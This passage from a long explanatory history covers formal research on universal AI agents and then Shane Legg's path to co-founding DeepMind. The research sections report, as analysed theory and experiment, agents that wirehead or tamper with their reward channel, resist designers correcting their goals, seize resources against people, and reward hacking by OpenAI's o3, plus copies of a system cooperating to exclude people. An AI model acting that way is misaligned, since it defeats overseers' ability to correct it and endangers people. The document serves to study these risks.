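Ring and Orseau then let the world read and change the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. In a special case they considered, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to zero. The ideal reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to keep its reward at the maximum, so it can lose reward only if its code is changed, and it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. Although its reward is faked, the agent in this case still receives true information about the world and can use it to avoid threats.

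The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to stay alive, since it must stay intelligent to keep learning, but survival alone does not achieve its goal. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the most suitable kind for AGI. Their conclusion resembles Schmidhuber's hope for curious machines and has the same gap, since nothing in the agent's utility function protects the people it learns about. Ring and Orseau also remarked that a Gödel machine would use the box.

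Ring and Orseau called most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments" and reserved the word "proof" for more rigorous work. The equivalence with a survival agent holds for an agent that already knows its environment and can turn into only one other program. They expected learning agents to behave similarly in the limit, but did not prove this.

### Hibbard's reply

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard answered that the problem comes from defining utility by what the agent observes. For example, he wants his dogs to be well, and when he can't see or hear them he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A device that showed him happy dogs would not satisfy this wish, because he cares about the dogs in his model of the world. He proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate its utility from the state of that model.

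Hibbard's main example has three hidden variables, each true or false, that follow a fixed pattern, except for a 1% chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of them and earns a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite its own observations. Hibbard proved that it will not use the box. While its observations are accurate, it can work out the third variable from earlier ones. If it overwrites them, the chance that the variables have departed from the expected pattern grows with every step, and its guesses get worse. Its utility is calculated from the third variable as its model represents it, and the model predicts that falsified observations would make that variable harder to estimate.

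This depends on the agent needing to keep observing its environment. Hibbard noted that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations and so has no reason to protect them. The designer must also describe what matters, for example "John Smith is healthy", before the agent has learned its model, and hope that the description matches the right part of whatever model the agent builds. Hibbard admitted that this cannot work in arbitrary environments, but expected it to work for agents designed for the physical world. He also conceded that he had shown only examples.

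*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* says that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. That is true, but an agent with an excellent model of the world could still have a slightly wrong description of what to value in it.

### Agents that can change their own goals

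An agent that cannot profit from falsifying its inputs might still rewrite its utility function, although Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs would preserve their goals implies that it would not. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues, including Hutter, found that whether this argument holds depends on how the agent values the future.

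In their model, every action includes a choice of the agent's next utility function or next policy. A real machine would have less control over itself, but an agent that makes no harmful changes when every change is possible will not make them when it has fewer options.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. One command would replace its utility function with a function that always returns 1. Suppose the agent has ten games left, would win six of them, and would win none after the change because it would no longer care how it moved. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

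| Agent | How it judges a future game | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, as if the change would not affect how it plays | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how the change will affect its play | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent issues the command. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command, so it may damage itself by accident, while the realistic agent chooses not to issue it.

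Their main theorem shows that if the realistic agent's original policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. This holds because adopting a policy that would act worse in some future situation lowers the value of the present action, so an optimal agent does not adopt it. The same reasoning applies to each later policy. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves identically. Hibbard had proved that some optimal agent leaves itself unchanged, but the new theorem is more useful to a designer because it covers all optimal agents of this kind, however they break ties.

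The theorem assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. It covers only situations that the agent reaches, and only changes the agent makes to itself, not changes by others. It also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins. Everitt and Hutter dealt with such tampering in a companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They separate the reward that a human principal intends from the reward that the agent observes, link the two with a delusion function, and let the agent use the observed reward as evidence about what the principal values.

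Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a mistaken goal, as the Gödel machine would. If the designers intended its goal to develop as it learned more about human values, it will want to stop that learning. It may even remove its habit of exploring, since exploration usually lowers the reward it expects. An agent that can edit itself may therefore undo the repairs that make AIXI explore enough.

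### What death is worth to AIXI

Neither of these models explains how AIXI itself regards death, which its equation does not include. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) address this question in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, and because of the halting problem no computation can remove them all. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing 0.03 as the probability that there will be no next percept and the agent will take no more actions, which is a natural definition of death.

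An agent that maximizes value provably acts exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. The reward is 0 because percepts that never arrive add nothing to the total, not because anyone chose that number.

Suppose an agent can live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.5 in each, or die now. Living is worth 5 and dying 0, so it lives. Now subtract 1 from every reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning this makes no difference, because it lowers every option equally. For this agent, the ten steps are now worth −5 but death is still worth 0, so it prefers to die. Martin and colleagues proved two general results for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death whenever it can.

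Survival also misleads an agent that has to learn about its environment. For example, AIXI might start out considering two environments equally likely, one safe and the other identical except that it kills AIXI with a probability of 10% at each step. After surviving 20 steps, AIXI gives the dangerous environment a probability of about 11%, and after 50 steps about 0.5%. It would reach the same conclusion if the danger were real, because only its death could count as evidence of the danger, and it can't learn from its death. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on the path it takes goes to zero whatever the true risk is.

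This does not extend to paths the agent avoids. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gathers no evidence about jumping, so it can keep believing that the fall would kill it. It grows more confident only when it takes risks and survives, which would be dangerous in a machine that operates a power station.

Martin and colleagues suggested that the effect of negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops a machine before it becomes too powerful. The agent would destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence, and its designer would not have to specify forbidden behaviour. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent is a safety risk and that designing a safe way for it to end itself is a significant problem.

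The result also depends on interpreting the missing probability as the chance of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Hutter wrote with Cole Wyeth, argues that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next. A designer could also add an explicit death state and give it any reward. AIXI's attitude to death is therefore partly a result of how Hutter wrote the equation, and other intelligent agents need not share it.

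### Rewards that cannot be trusted

A reward can be wrong without any tampering. OpenAI researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game, and it circled in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, while it lost every race. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes this and wireheading as the same problem. Hutter, Orseau and Legg were co-authors, so this is the only paper in the series that connects Legg's early concern with a formal model.

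In their model, every state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, and an unknown corruption function connects the two. In another of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

Their first theorem is that no agent can do well if every kind of corruption is possible. They measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with one that knew the true situation from the start. Any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

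The proof pairs every possible world with its mirror image. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.4 for baking cakes. In one world these are the true rewards. In the mirror world the true rewards are 0 and 0.6, and the corruption reverses them. The robot observes the same things in both worlds, so even a more intelligent robot could not tell them apart. If it stays in the shower, its true reward per step is 1 in the first world and 0 in the mirror world. If it bakes, its true reward is 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the mirror. The two rewards always add up to 1 per step, so any gain in one world is matched by an equal loss in the other.

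Everitt and colleagues therefore made the problem easier. They assumed that at most a few states are corrupt, that the agent can get from any state to any other and stay there, and that most states have a fairly high true reward. They considered one agent that maximizes the observed reward and another that treats it only as evidence about the true reward, which it tries to maximize. Both can still fail almost completely. With ten states that might be corrupt, the worst-case regret approaches 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

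The first agent maximizes the reward it observes, so it predictably fails by going to the shower, where its reward sensor malfunctions. The second agent tries to maximize the reward its designers intended, but it can fail too. Even after visiting every state, it cannot check which observed rewards are false, so it settles on the state that looks best. The same observations could have come from a world in which that state's reward is the corrupt one. An agent with the right goal therefore also needs data that lets it detect false rewards.

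Better data would let an agent learn about a state without being in it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so it never gets evidence that the reward is false. An agent could instead watch an expert, read stories about what people value, or receive careful human evaluations of situations it is not in. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt ones. If at most one state is corrupt, three are enough, because two true reports outnumber a false one. An agent that seeks the true reward then does as well in the long run, on average, as one that knew it from the start. The theorem does not cover an agent that maximizes observed reward, which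 could learn that the shower's reward is false and still prefer it.

Learning may be slow. Their proof uses an agent that moves at random, and the bound on its learning time grows very quickly, reaching about 21 billion steps for ten states, four actions and a typical journey of at most five steps between any two states. A sensible agent would need far fewer, but the paper gives no better figure. The majority vote also assumes that errors depend on where the agent is. If the stories share a prejudice, or the expert always makes the same mistake, all the observers agree on something false. Everitt and colleagues suggested analysing such errors under different assumptions.

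Their other remedy is quantilization, in which the agent optimizes less by picking at random among states with a high observed reward. It is then less likely to land on a corrupt state than an agent that always picks the highest. If 100 states look good and two of them are corrupt, a random choice has a 98% chance of being uncorrupted. This helps only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and the agent gives up the extra reward the best state would have offered.

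### Why a capable agent would test its reward

Everitt and colleagues showed that reward data can be ambiguous. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a capable agent would notice the ambiguity and act on it.

They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which truthfully reports how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the display, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two models of the world fit everything the agent has experienced. In what the paper calls the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it is the number the camera sees. The designers want the agent to adopt the distal model, but the two make the same predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

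The agent can find out which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it thinks the models are equally likely. If the distal model is right, the paper doesn't change the reward, and the agent loses almost nothing by trying it. If the proximal model is right, the reward rises to 1 and the agent can leave the paper there, gaining 0.4 per step, or about 400 in total. The expected gain from the test is therefore about 200, and it would still be about 4 if the agent gave the proximal model a probability of only 1%.

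The agent will discover that the proximal model is right, because its reward does come from the camera. The designers cannot prevent this by sending more rewards, since every reward fits both models. Even a penalty for covering the camera would reach the agent through the camera, so the agent could learn to avoid the penalty while still tampering.

Once the agent found the trick, it would have an incentive to keep the paper in place and stop anyone from removing it. It could always use more energy and materials to make its reward slightly more secure, and people need the same resources. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

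That conclusion needs more than the ambiguity. The paper presents it as an argument "given a few assumptions", and there are six:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as people do, so the proximal model will occur to it. A system that has experienced only one game might never think of the camera. But few people would call such a system advanced.
2. The agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands what it can gain by learning. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows that even an ideal agent may never explore. A trained system may also act on habits and not plan for reward at all, which is the most serious objection to the whole argument.
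3. The agent has no strong bias towards the distal model. Systems trained on human writing know what people usually mean by a task, and this might provide such a bias. In the example above, however, the bias would have to be very strong, because even a 1% probability made the test worthwhile.
4. The test is cheap according to both models. Designers can make tampering difficult or expensive, but the agent needs only one cheap opportunity in its whole life.
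5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough ways to act can probably do it. This is a broad claim, and Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary that otherwise accepts the argument, concedes that it fails for an AI restricted to simple actions. Restrictions protect people only for as long as they hold, and they also limit how useful the agent can be.
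6. An advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest it can win. Towards AI compares this with playing Go against AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program. But both players start a game of Go with equal resources, whereas people would begin this contest in control of the power stations, the factories and the agent's own hardware.

The first four assumptions support the claim that the agent will tamper, and the last two are needed for the claim that people cannot stop it. So someone can accept that the agent will tamper and still doubt that this would lead to catastrophe. Evidence from the boat race and similar cases supports only the claim about tampering.

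### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and colleagues also discuss several possible remedies and their main concerns about each. The remedies include agents that look only a short way ahead, agents that imitate people, quantilization, and risk aversion. Cohen and Hutter had worked out a version of risk aversion in their 2020 paper *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

The pessimistic agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they pass a threshold. It then judges each plan by the worst result any of these models predicts. Suppose it has three models, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A bold plan is worth 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third, and a cautious plan is worth 0.5 in all of them. An ordinary agent averages over the models, values the bold plan at 0.855 and chooses it. A pessimistic agent with a threshold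 of 0.9 also chooses the bold plan, since it drops the third model. With a threshold of 0.99 it keeps the third model, values the bold plan at 0 and chooses the cautious one.

Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, never cause an unprecedented event, even if the designer has not listed the events to avoid. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that agrees with the true one until the event occurs and then predicts no more reward. No experience can contradict this model before the event, so it keeps its weight, and a pessimistic enough agent keeps considering it. The dogmatic prior paralyses AIXI with the same kind of threat, which here works as a safeguard. The proof requires the agent's set of models to include these threatening ones.

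The agent would learn nothing if it avoided everything new, so at each step it may hand the decision to a mentor, who can be a person. The second theorem is that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero.

The drawback is that the agent is cautious about everything new, good or bad. It will not be the first to try a treatment that would cure a disease, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will ever do much better than its mentor. Once the mentor has caused some kind of accident, that kind is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing one. The theorem guarantees that a high enough threshold exists, but the designer has to choose it. If it is too low, the protection is lost, and if it is too high, the agent asks for help for a very long time. The agent is also an idealization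 that no computer can run.

### An agent inside its world

All the models so far start from AIXI and add some contact between the agent and the world. Researchers at MIRI thought the underlying design was the problem. AIXI's equation places the agent outside the environment, and since no computer can run AIXI, none of the computable worlds it considers contains AIXI itself. In the critics' example, AIXI can learn what anvils do to other objects but has no reason to think that the computer on the table does its thinking, so it might drop an anvil on the computer to see what happens.

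Interpreting missing probability as death solves only part of this problem. It lets AIXI represent the end of its percepts, but AIXI still cannot learn what would cause that end, since an agent learns nothing from its own death. Gradual damage is even harder to handle. The equation takes the best action at every future step, so AIXI assumes it will keep choosing perfectly whatever happens to its hardware. A blow that ruined its reasoning but left its camera working would seem harmless to it, apart from any effect on its percepts.

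In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI compared AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, can think about it as a whole, and is not made of anything in it. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and it is made of parts that the world can rearrange. Demski and Garrabrant argued that this causes problems with making decisions, learning, trusting one's future self and controlling one's own parts. The Löbian obstacle that Schmidhuber's machine faces is one case of the problem of trusting one's future self.

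Some of the universal AI theorists had already begun to model the agent as part of its environment. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, treated the agent's memory as part of the environment, which can therefore alter it. They showed that in some environments only an agent that acts at random can be optimal. For example, if the environment keeps resetting an agent's memory, an agent that always acts the same way in the same situation will repeat a mistake forever, while one that sometimes chooses at random will eventually do something else.

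In 2023 Hutter and colleagues defined Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Instead of searching through every possible plan, it learns good behaviour partly from its own past actions. They proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and has the same top score on the Legg–Hutter measure. Self-AIXI meets one requirement for an embedded agent, because it learns about its own behaviour. But as it approaches AIXI, it presumably inherits AIXI's blind spots.

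Wyeth and Hutter addressed MIRI's criticism directly in 2025, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Until then, most claims about the anvil problem and similar failures had been informal. They concentrate on a variant of AIXI that treats its whole history, including its own actions, as the output of one unknown program, and prove that some of the commonly alleged failures occur. This was a considerable concession from Hutter, who devised AIXI. Including the agent's actions in the world it predicts does not seem to prevent the failures.

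*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues including Hutter, extends the idea to several agents that have to predict one another. If an agent is uncertain about its own future actions, choosing an action also gives it evidence about other agents that run a similar program. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own always refuses to cooperate. But an agent that is 90% sure the other will choose as it does expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from refusing, so it cooperates.

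Unlike AIXI, this theory covers agents that share a world with others like themselves. It does not yet show how an agent foresees damage to its own hardware, and its ideal agents, like AIXI, are uncomputable. The cooperation is also worrying, because copies of one system could cooperate with one another on these grounds, while people, who do not run a similar program, might be left out.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

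The results about missing information apply most widely. The mirror-world proof does not assume that the agent is an AIXI, plans well or wants reward. It shows that no learner, however large, can identify the true reward from reward data alone if any corruption is possible. A trained language model avoids this limit only because it also learns from other information, such as what people have written about their aims, so its safety depends on the quality of that information.

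The results about incentives apply only to systems that plan to obtain reward. As Alex Turner argued in 2022, training uses reward to strengthen some behaviour and weaken other behaviour, and it need not produce a system that has reward as its goal. People often compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, although many use contraception. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* covers this objection and whether the comparison with evolution is close enough to be reassuring. Nobody has proved whether trained systems will have reward as their goal, since that depends on what training does to a particular network.

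Safety guarantees transfer least well to trained networks. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it optimizes exactly and knows what its self-modifications will do, and the pessimistic agent is safe because its models include the right threats. A trained network only approximates these conditions, and a small departure from them could matter in the rare situations the guarantee was meant to cover.

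Experiments can show whether trained systems behave like the agents in these proofs. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* describes tests in which a model tries to earn points and can exploit a flaw or give up some points for a legitimate hint. OpenAI's o3 was more likely to cheat if it had chosen to look at the environment's source code early on. It also cheated more when the researchers re-ran the task from just after that choice than when they let it choose again. The most capable models acted somewhat rationally when the researchers varied how many points they had to give up for the hint. These results are weak evidence for the planning that Cohen and colleagues assume, because the models had been told to maximize points and might not pursue reward without being asked.

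A similar outcome can have a different cause. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, from July 2026, reports on language-model agents that received a small bonus for correct predictions and collapsed into predictable behaviour, as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would. But the paper traces the collapse to the training algorithm, which compares several attempts at a task and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread within the group. When every attempt fails, only differences in the tiny bonus remain, and the division turns them into a full-strength signal. Making the bonus smaller changed nothing unless it was zero. The collapse did not require an agent that planned its own delusion, and a designer who assumed it did would have overlooked the fault in the training algorithm.

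## How Legg went from Lugano to co-founding DeepMind

By the time Ring and Orseau published their work on the delusion box in 2011, Legg had stopped working on the theory of ideal agents and was helping to run DeepMind, a start-up in London. He had brought Hutter's mathematics with him. He also knew the Americans who were most excited about superintelligence, or most afraid of it, and one of them provided most of the company's initial funding.

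### New Zealand, New York and Lugano

Legg is from New Zealand and has degrees in mathematics, statistics, economics and computer science. He wrote his master's thesis on Solomonoff induction at the University of Auckland in the mid-1990s, so he knew the theory at the centre of universal AI several years before Hutter turned it into AIXI. He then spent two and a half years as a database programmer. He told Despres in *Interview with Shane Legg* (undated, but apparently from 2008 or 2009) that the job taught him that "a regular job in a regular office doing regular things" was not for him.

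He then wrote software, mostly for American AI companies, according to a short biography in Upcoming (2009), an events listing. He worked for Ben Goertzel, among others, whose New York start-up Webmind was trying to build a general thinking machine. In those years Legg read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil projected the growth of computing power and concluded that machines would match people within about thirty years. Legg told TIME that his forecast of human-level AI goes back to that book, and he took it seriously enough to return to university. He began his doctorate in Lugano in 2003.

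Kurzweil's book gave Legg a date for human-level AI and a reason to hurry. Legg was already interested in the subject and had finished his thesis on Solomonoff induction before the book came out.

### The origin of the term AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, in a paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud on the military dangers of new technology, but hardly anyone adopted it. Legg came up with it independently in 2002, and he and Goertzel made it popular. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates its spread to 2007, when Goertzel used it at Legg's suggestion.

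A new term was useful because "artificial intelligence" had come to cover programs that did one job, such as playing chess or diagnosing an illness. The researchers who named the field in 1955 had proposed that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Most of the field had since dropped that ambition, and Goertzel and Legg were reviving it.

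### Why he turned to the brain

Legg's thesis had given him reasons to leave pure theory. He had proved a theorem that favoured experiment, and he could not predict whether anyone would make AIXI efficient. Neuroscientists were also finding that the brain learns from reward much as some programs do, so researchers could study the brain as a working example of a general learner.

Legg told Despres that researchers had made good progress in the previous five years with recurrent neural networks, which feed part of their output back in and so can retain information from earlier inputs. Schmidhuber's group in Lugano had long specialised in them. Legg thought the area was "ripe for a revolution" and hoped to take part.

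With a postdoctoral grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation, he moved into neuroscience and joined the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, which builds mathematical models of how brains learn. Much of his Halloween talk of October 2009 was still about universal AI. He told an audience of about fifty that the program Veness and Hutter had based on AIXI was learning draughts and would move on to chess. The later slides covered restricted Boltzmann machines, which are small neural networks that learn which features tend to occur together and can be stacked into a deeper network. They also covered experiments with genetically modified mice in which scientists could switch parts of the brain's reward system on and off. According to Wood, Legg had asked several people in that field whether they would understand the reward system well before 2020, and they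 typically answered that they would understand it well before then.

Those researchers were judging their own field, so their confidence is weak evidence. But it explains why Legg expected studying the brain to bring progress sooner than proving theorems would.

Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and then a video game designer. His studio, Elixir, closed in 2005 after its most ambitious game disappointed players, and he then took a doctorate in neuroscience. Hodson describes the doctorate as a planned step towards AGI in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article based on 25 mostly anonymous sources. One of Hassabis's papers reported that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences, which suggests that remembering and imagining are connected. Australian researchers questioned the doctoral findings in 2018.

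In a talk in August 2010, Hassabis said he wanted to build AGI by copying the brain's general methods, such as the way it replays the day's experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them. Some researchers had tried to write down all the rules of thought, which he considered too subtle for that. Others were trying to copy the brain's physical networks, which he compared to working out how Microsoft Excel works by examining a computer's transistors.

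Legg's thesis had treated copying the physical networks as a serious option, but DeepMind followed Hassabis, whose idea about replay proved practical. The company's first well-known program learned seven Atari games with a neural network that repeatedly went over its stored experiences. It received the screen image as input and the score as its reward. This is the exchange between agent and environment from Hutter's theory, with a neural network as the agent.

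### The theorists and the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute, an American charity, followed the Lugano work from a distance until Legg finished his doctorate. He then won a $10,000 prize from its sister organisation, the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The prize was for a thesis he had already written, so the money cannot have influenced its content.

The institute brought the theorists and its supporters together at its annual Singularity Summit. Hutter and Schmidhuber both spoke at the October 2009 summit in New York. The New Atlantis (2009) reported on Hutter's talk with some mockery. Hutter spent ten minutes on Ockham's razor and Turing machines, then claimed that his formalism could help to work out what an advanced intelligence would be like, including whether it would take drugs, have offspring, kill itself or improve itself. He also said that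 AIXI sets an upper limit on intelligence, which might lie below what people meant by the Singularity. The reporter doubted that anyone could learn so much from computable functions.

Most of these questions came up again three years later in Hutter's reply to Chalmers, who had presented his argument on the same day of the same summit. Chalmers suggested creating the first superhuman AIs inside a simulated world and keeping out all information about the real one. Earlier that day, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute had argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill everyone, and that a well-engineered AI could keep its goals permanently.

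Legg spoke on universal measures of intelligence at the 2010 summit in San Francisco. The programme in *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) also lists him on a panel with Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the psychologist John Tooby. Goertzel had closer ties to the institute and was its director of research for a time, according to the introduction to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020).

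Both Legg and Goertzel criticised the institute's ideas in writing around this time, yet they discussed the same questions at its events.

### How they reached Peter Thiel

Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, paid for the summits. Several accounts of how the founders reached him each credit a different person.

Hodson's account centres on Hassabis, who spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak so that he could have a minute with Thiel. A small DeepMind logo on his first slide was the company's first appearance in public. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), written with what his publisher calls unprecedented access to Hassabis, gives Legg a larger part. According to millicosm, in *Book Review*, the book describes Legg taking Hassabis to the summit and introducing him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

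The two versions are compatible. Hassabis may well have needed a year to get an invitation, and Legg, as a prizewinner and fellow speaker, was the obvious person to help him. Mallaby's version is more recent and draws on better access. It explains how a neuroscientist with no connection to the institute reached its main donor. It also means that Yudkowsky, who thought a badly made AGI would probably kill everyone, helped one of the first companies set up to build AGI get funding.

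Thiel's motives are less clear. At the 2009 summit he said that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to join in and "save the world", according to a second report in The New Atlantis (2009). That year he also said his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, because he thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. Yet his firm, Founders Fund, also made its money by backing ideas that others dismissed. Shortform (2026), summarising an interview with Mallaby, credits Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm, with championing DeepMind when most investors saw AI as a dead end. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong reader's account of Mallaby's book, by late 2012 Thiel would invest no more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Someone who mainly wanted to speed up the Singularity would hardly have minded DeepMind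 becoming mainstream.

The published funding figures differ a little. Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) reports that Founders Fund paid $1.85 million for a quarter of the company, valuing it at $7.4 million. Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, of which Thiel provided £1.4 million, or 70%. He gives the official founding date as 15 November 2010. The third founder was Mustafa Suleyman, a school friend of Hassabis. The company moved into an attic on Russell Square, across the road from the university.

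### Safety in the founding plan

Hassabis showed investors a two-step plan with no mention of safety. He repeated the steps in a conversation at Stanford reported by McDowell (2026): "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else."

The founders disagreed about how urgent AI safety was. In The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, published around the time of the founding, Hassabis said that AI was "so far away from anything being dangerous or sentient" that researchers had to do much more work before they could analyse the dangers properly. Legg was much more worried, as his 2011 interview shows, but hardly more hopeful about early safety work. He had told Despres that he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety but was "not expecting much" because the problem was so tricky.

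Legg told TIME that he often talked to DeepMind applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers" and he wanted to see how they reacted. So he did not hide his worries, but he was testing whether applicants could think about AGI, and someone could pass without caring much about the danger.

According to passages from Mallaby quoted in *Book review*, Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a single project offered the best chance of reaching AGI safely. He imagined gathering an elite group of scientists in a secluded place, like the makers of the atomic bomb in New Mexico, to concentrate on building a safe superintelligence.

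Hassabis's plan was close to the single-project strategy for which Legg had criticised the institute in 2009, except that it relied on having the best people and no close rivals rather than on a proof. It was easier to start but depended on DeepMind staying well ahead, and Legg already feared an arms race.

### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million. Hodson writes that Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000% return. On £1.4 million, that comes to roughly £70 million, which would fit if later investors had diluted Founders Fund's stake from a quarter to about 18%.

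Accounts differ on whether the founders had to sell. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund its research by designing games. According to both reviews of Mallaby's book, he writes that money was tight because AI researchers had become expensive, and that Hassabis hated spending half his time raising funds. Mallaby's account seems more likely, given that Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012.

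Google noticed DeepMind after Elon Musk, a small shareholder, boasted about it to Larry Page, one of Google's founders. Musk then tried to buy the company. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google could credibly promise enough computing power. Page, however, thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. That view is close to Schmidhuber's and far from Legg's, so DeepMind's founders had reason to want some control over what Google did with AGI.

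### The ethics board and what became of it

Hodson gives the most detailed account of the safeguards, citing a person familiar with the deal. In the year before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, so that Google could not take over the technology by itself. The companies never named the members, but another source told Hodson that all three founders were on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics had been a priority from the earliest days.

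Mallaby describes an oversight meeting at the offices of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, to which DeepMind had invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. They heard DeepMind's plans, and in 2015 Musk helped found a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis felt that the two men had double-crossed him. The body that met at SpaceX may not be the one in the contract, because a panel with legal control of a technology differs from a group of advisers that includes the head of another company. According to *Book review*, Suleyman had pressed Google hardest for an ethics and safety board but lacked the political skill to make it work.

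millicosm calls the whole arrangement a complete failure and writes that no oversight committee exists today. Google merged DeepMind with its own AI laboratory in 2023. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the daily running of the company to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google abolished the separate post of chief executive, and the new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet. Even without a formal end to the contract, little is left of the independent company it was meant to protect.

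The sale also came with a condition about military work. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a 2026 commentary, contrasts this condition with Google's agreement to let the American Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. The researcher Alex Turner tried to stop the agreement and resigned after failing.

If Hodson described the contract correctly, it had a weakness from the start, because the board would control only AGI and somebody had to decide when AGI existed. In September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg said it was premature to claim that anyone had achieved AGI, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had made that claim. On his view, the board's power over DeepMind's technology would not yet have begun. Systems well short of AGI can still be dangerous,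 and the agreement seems not to have covered them.

### The TESCREAL dispute

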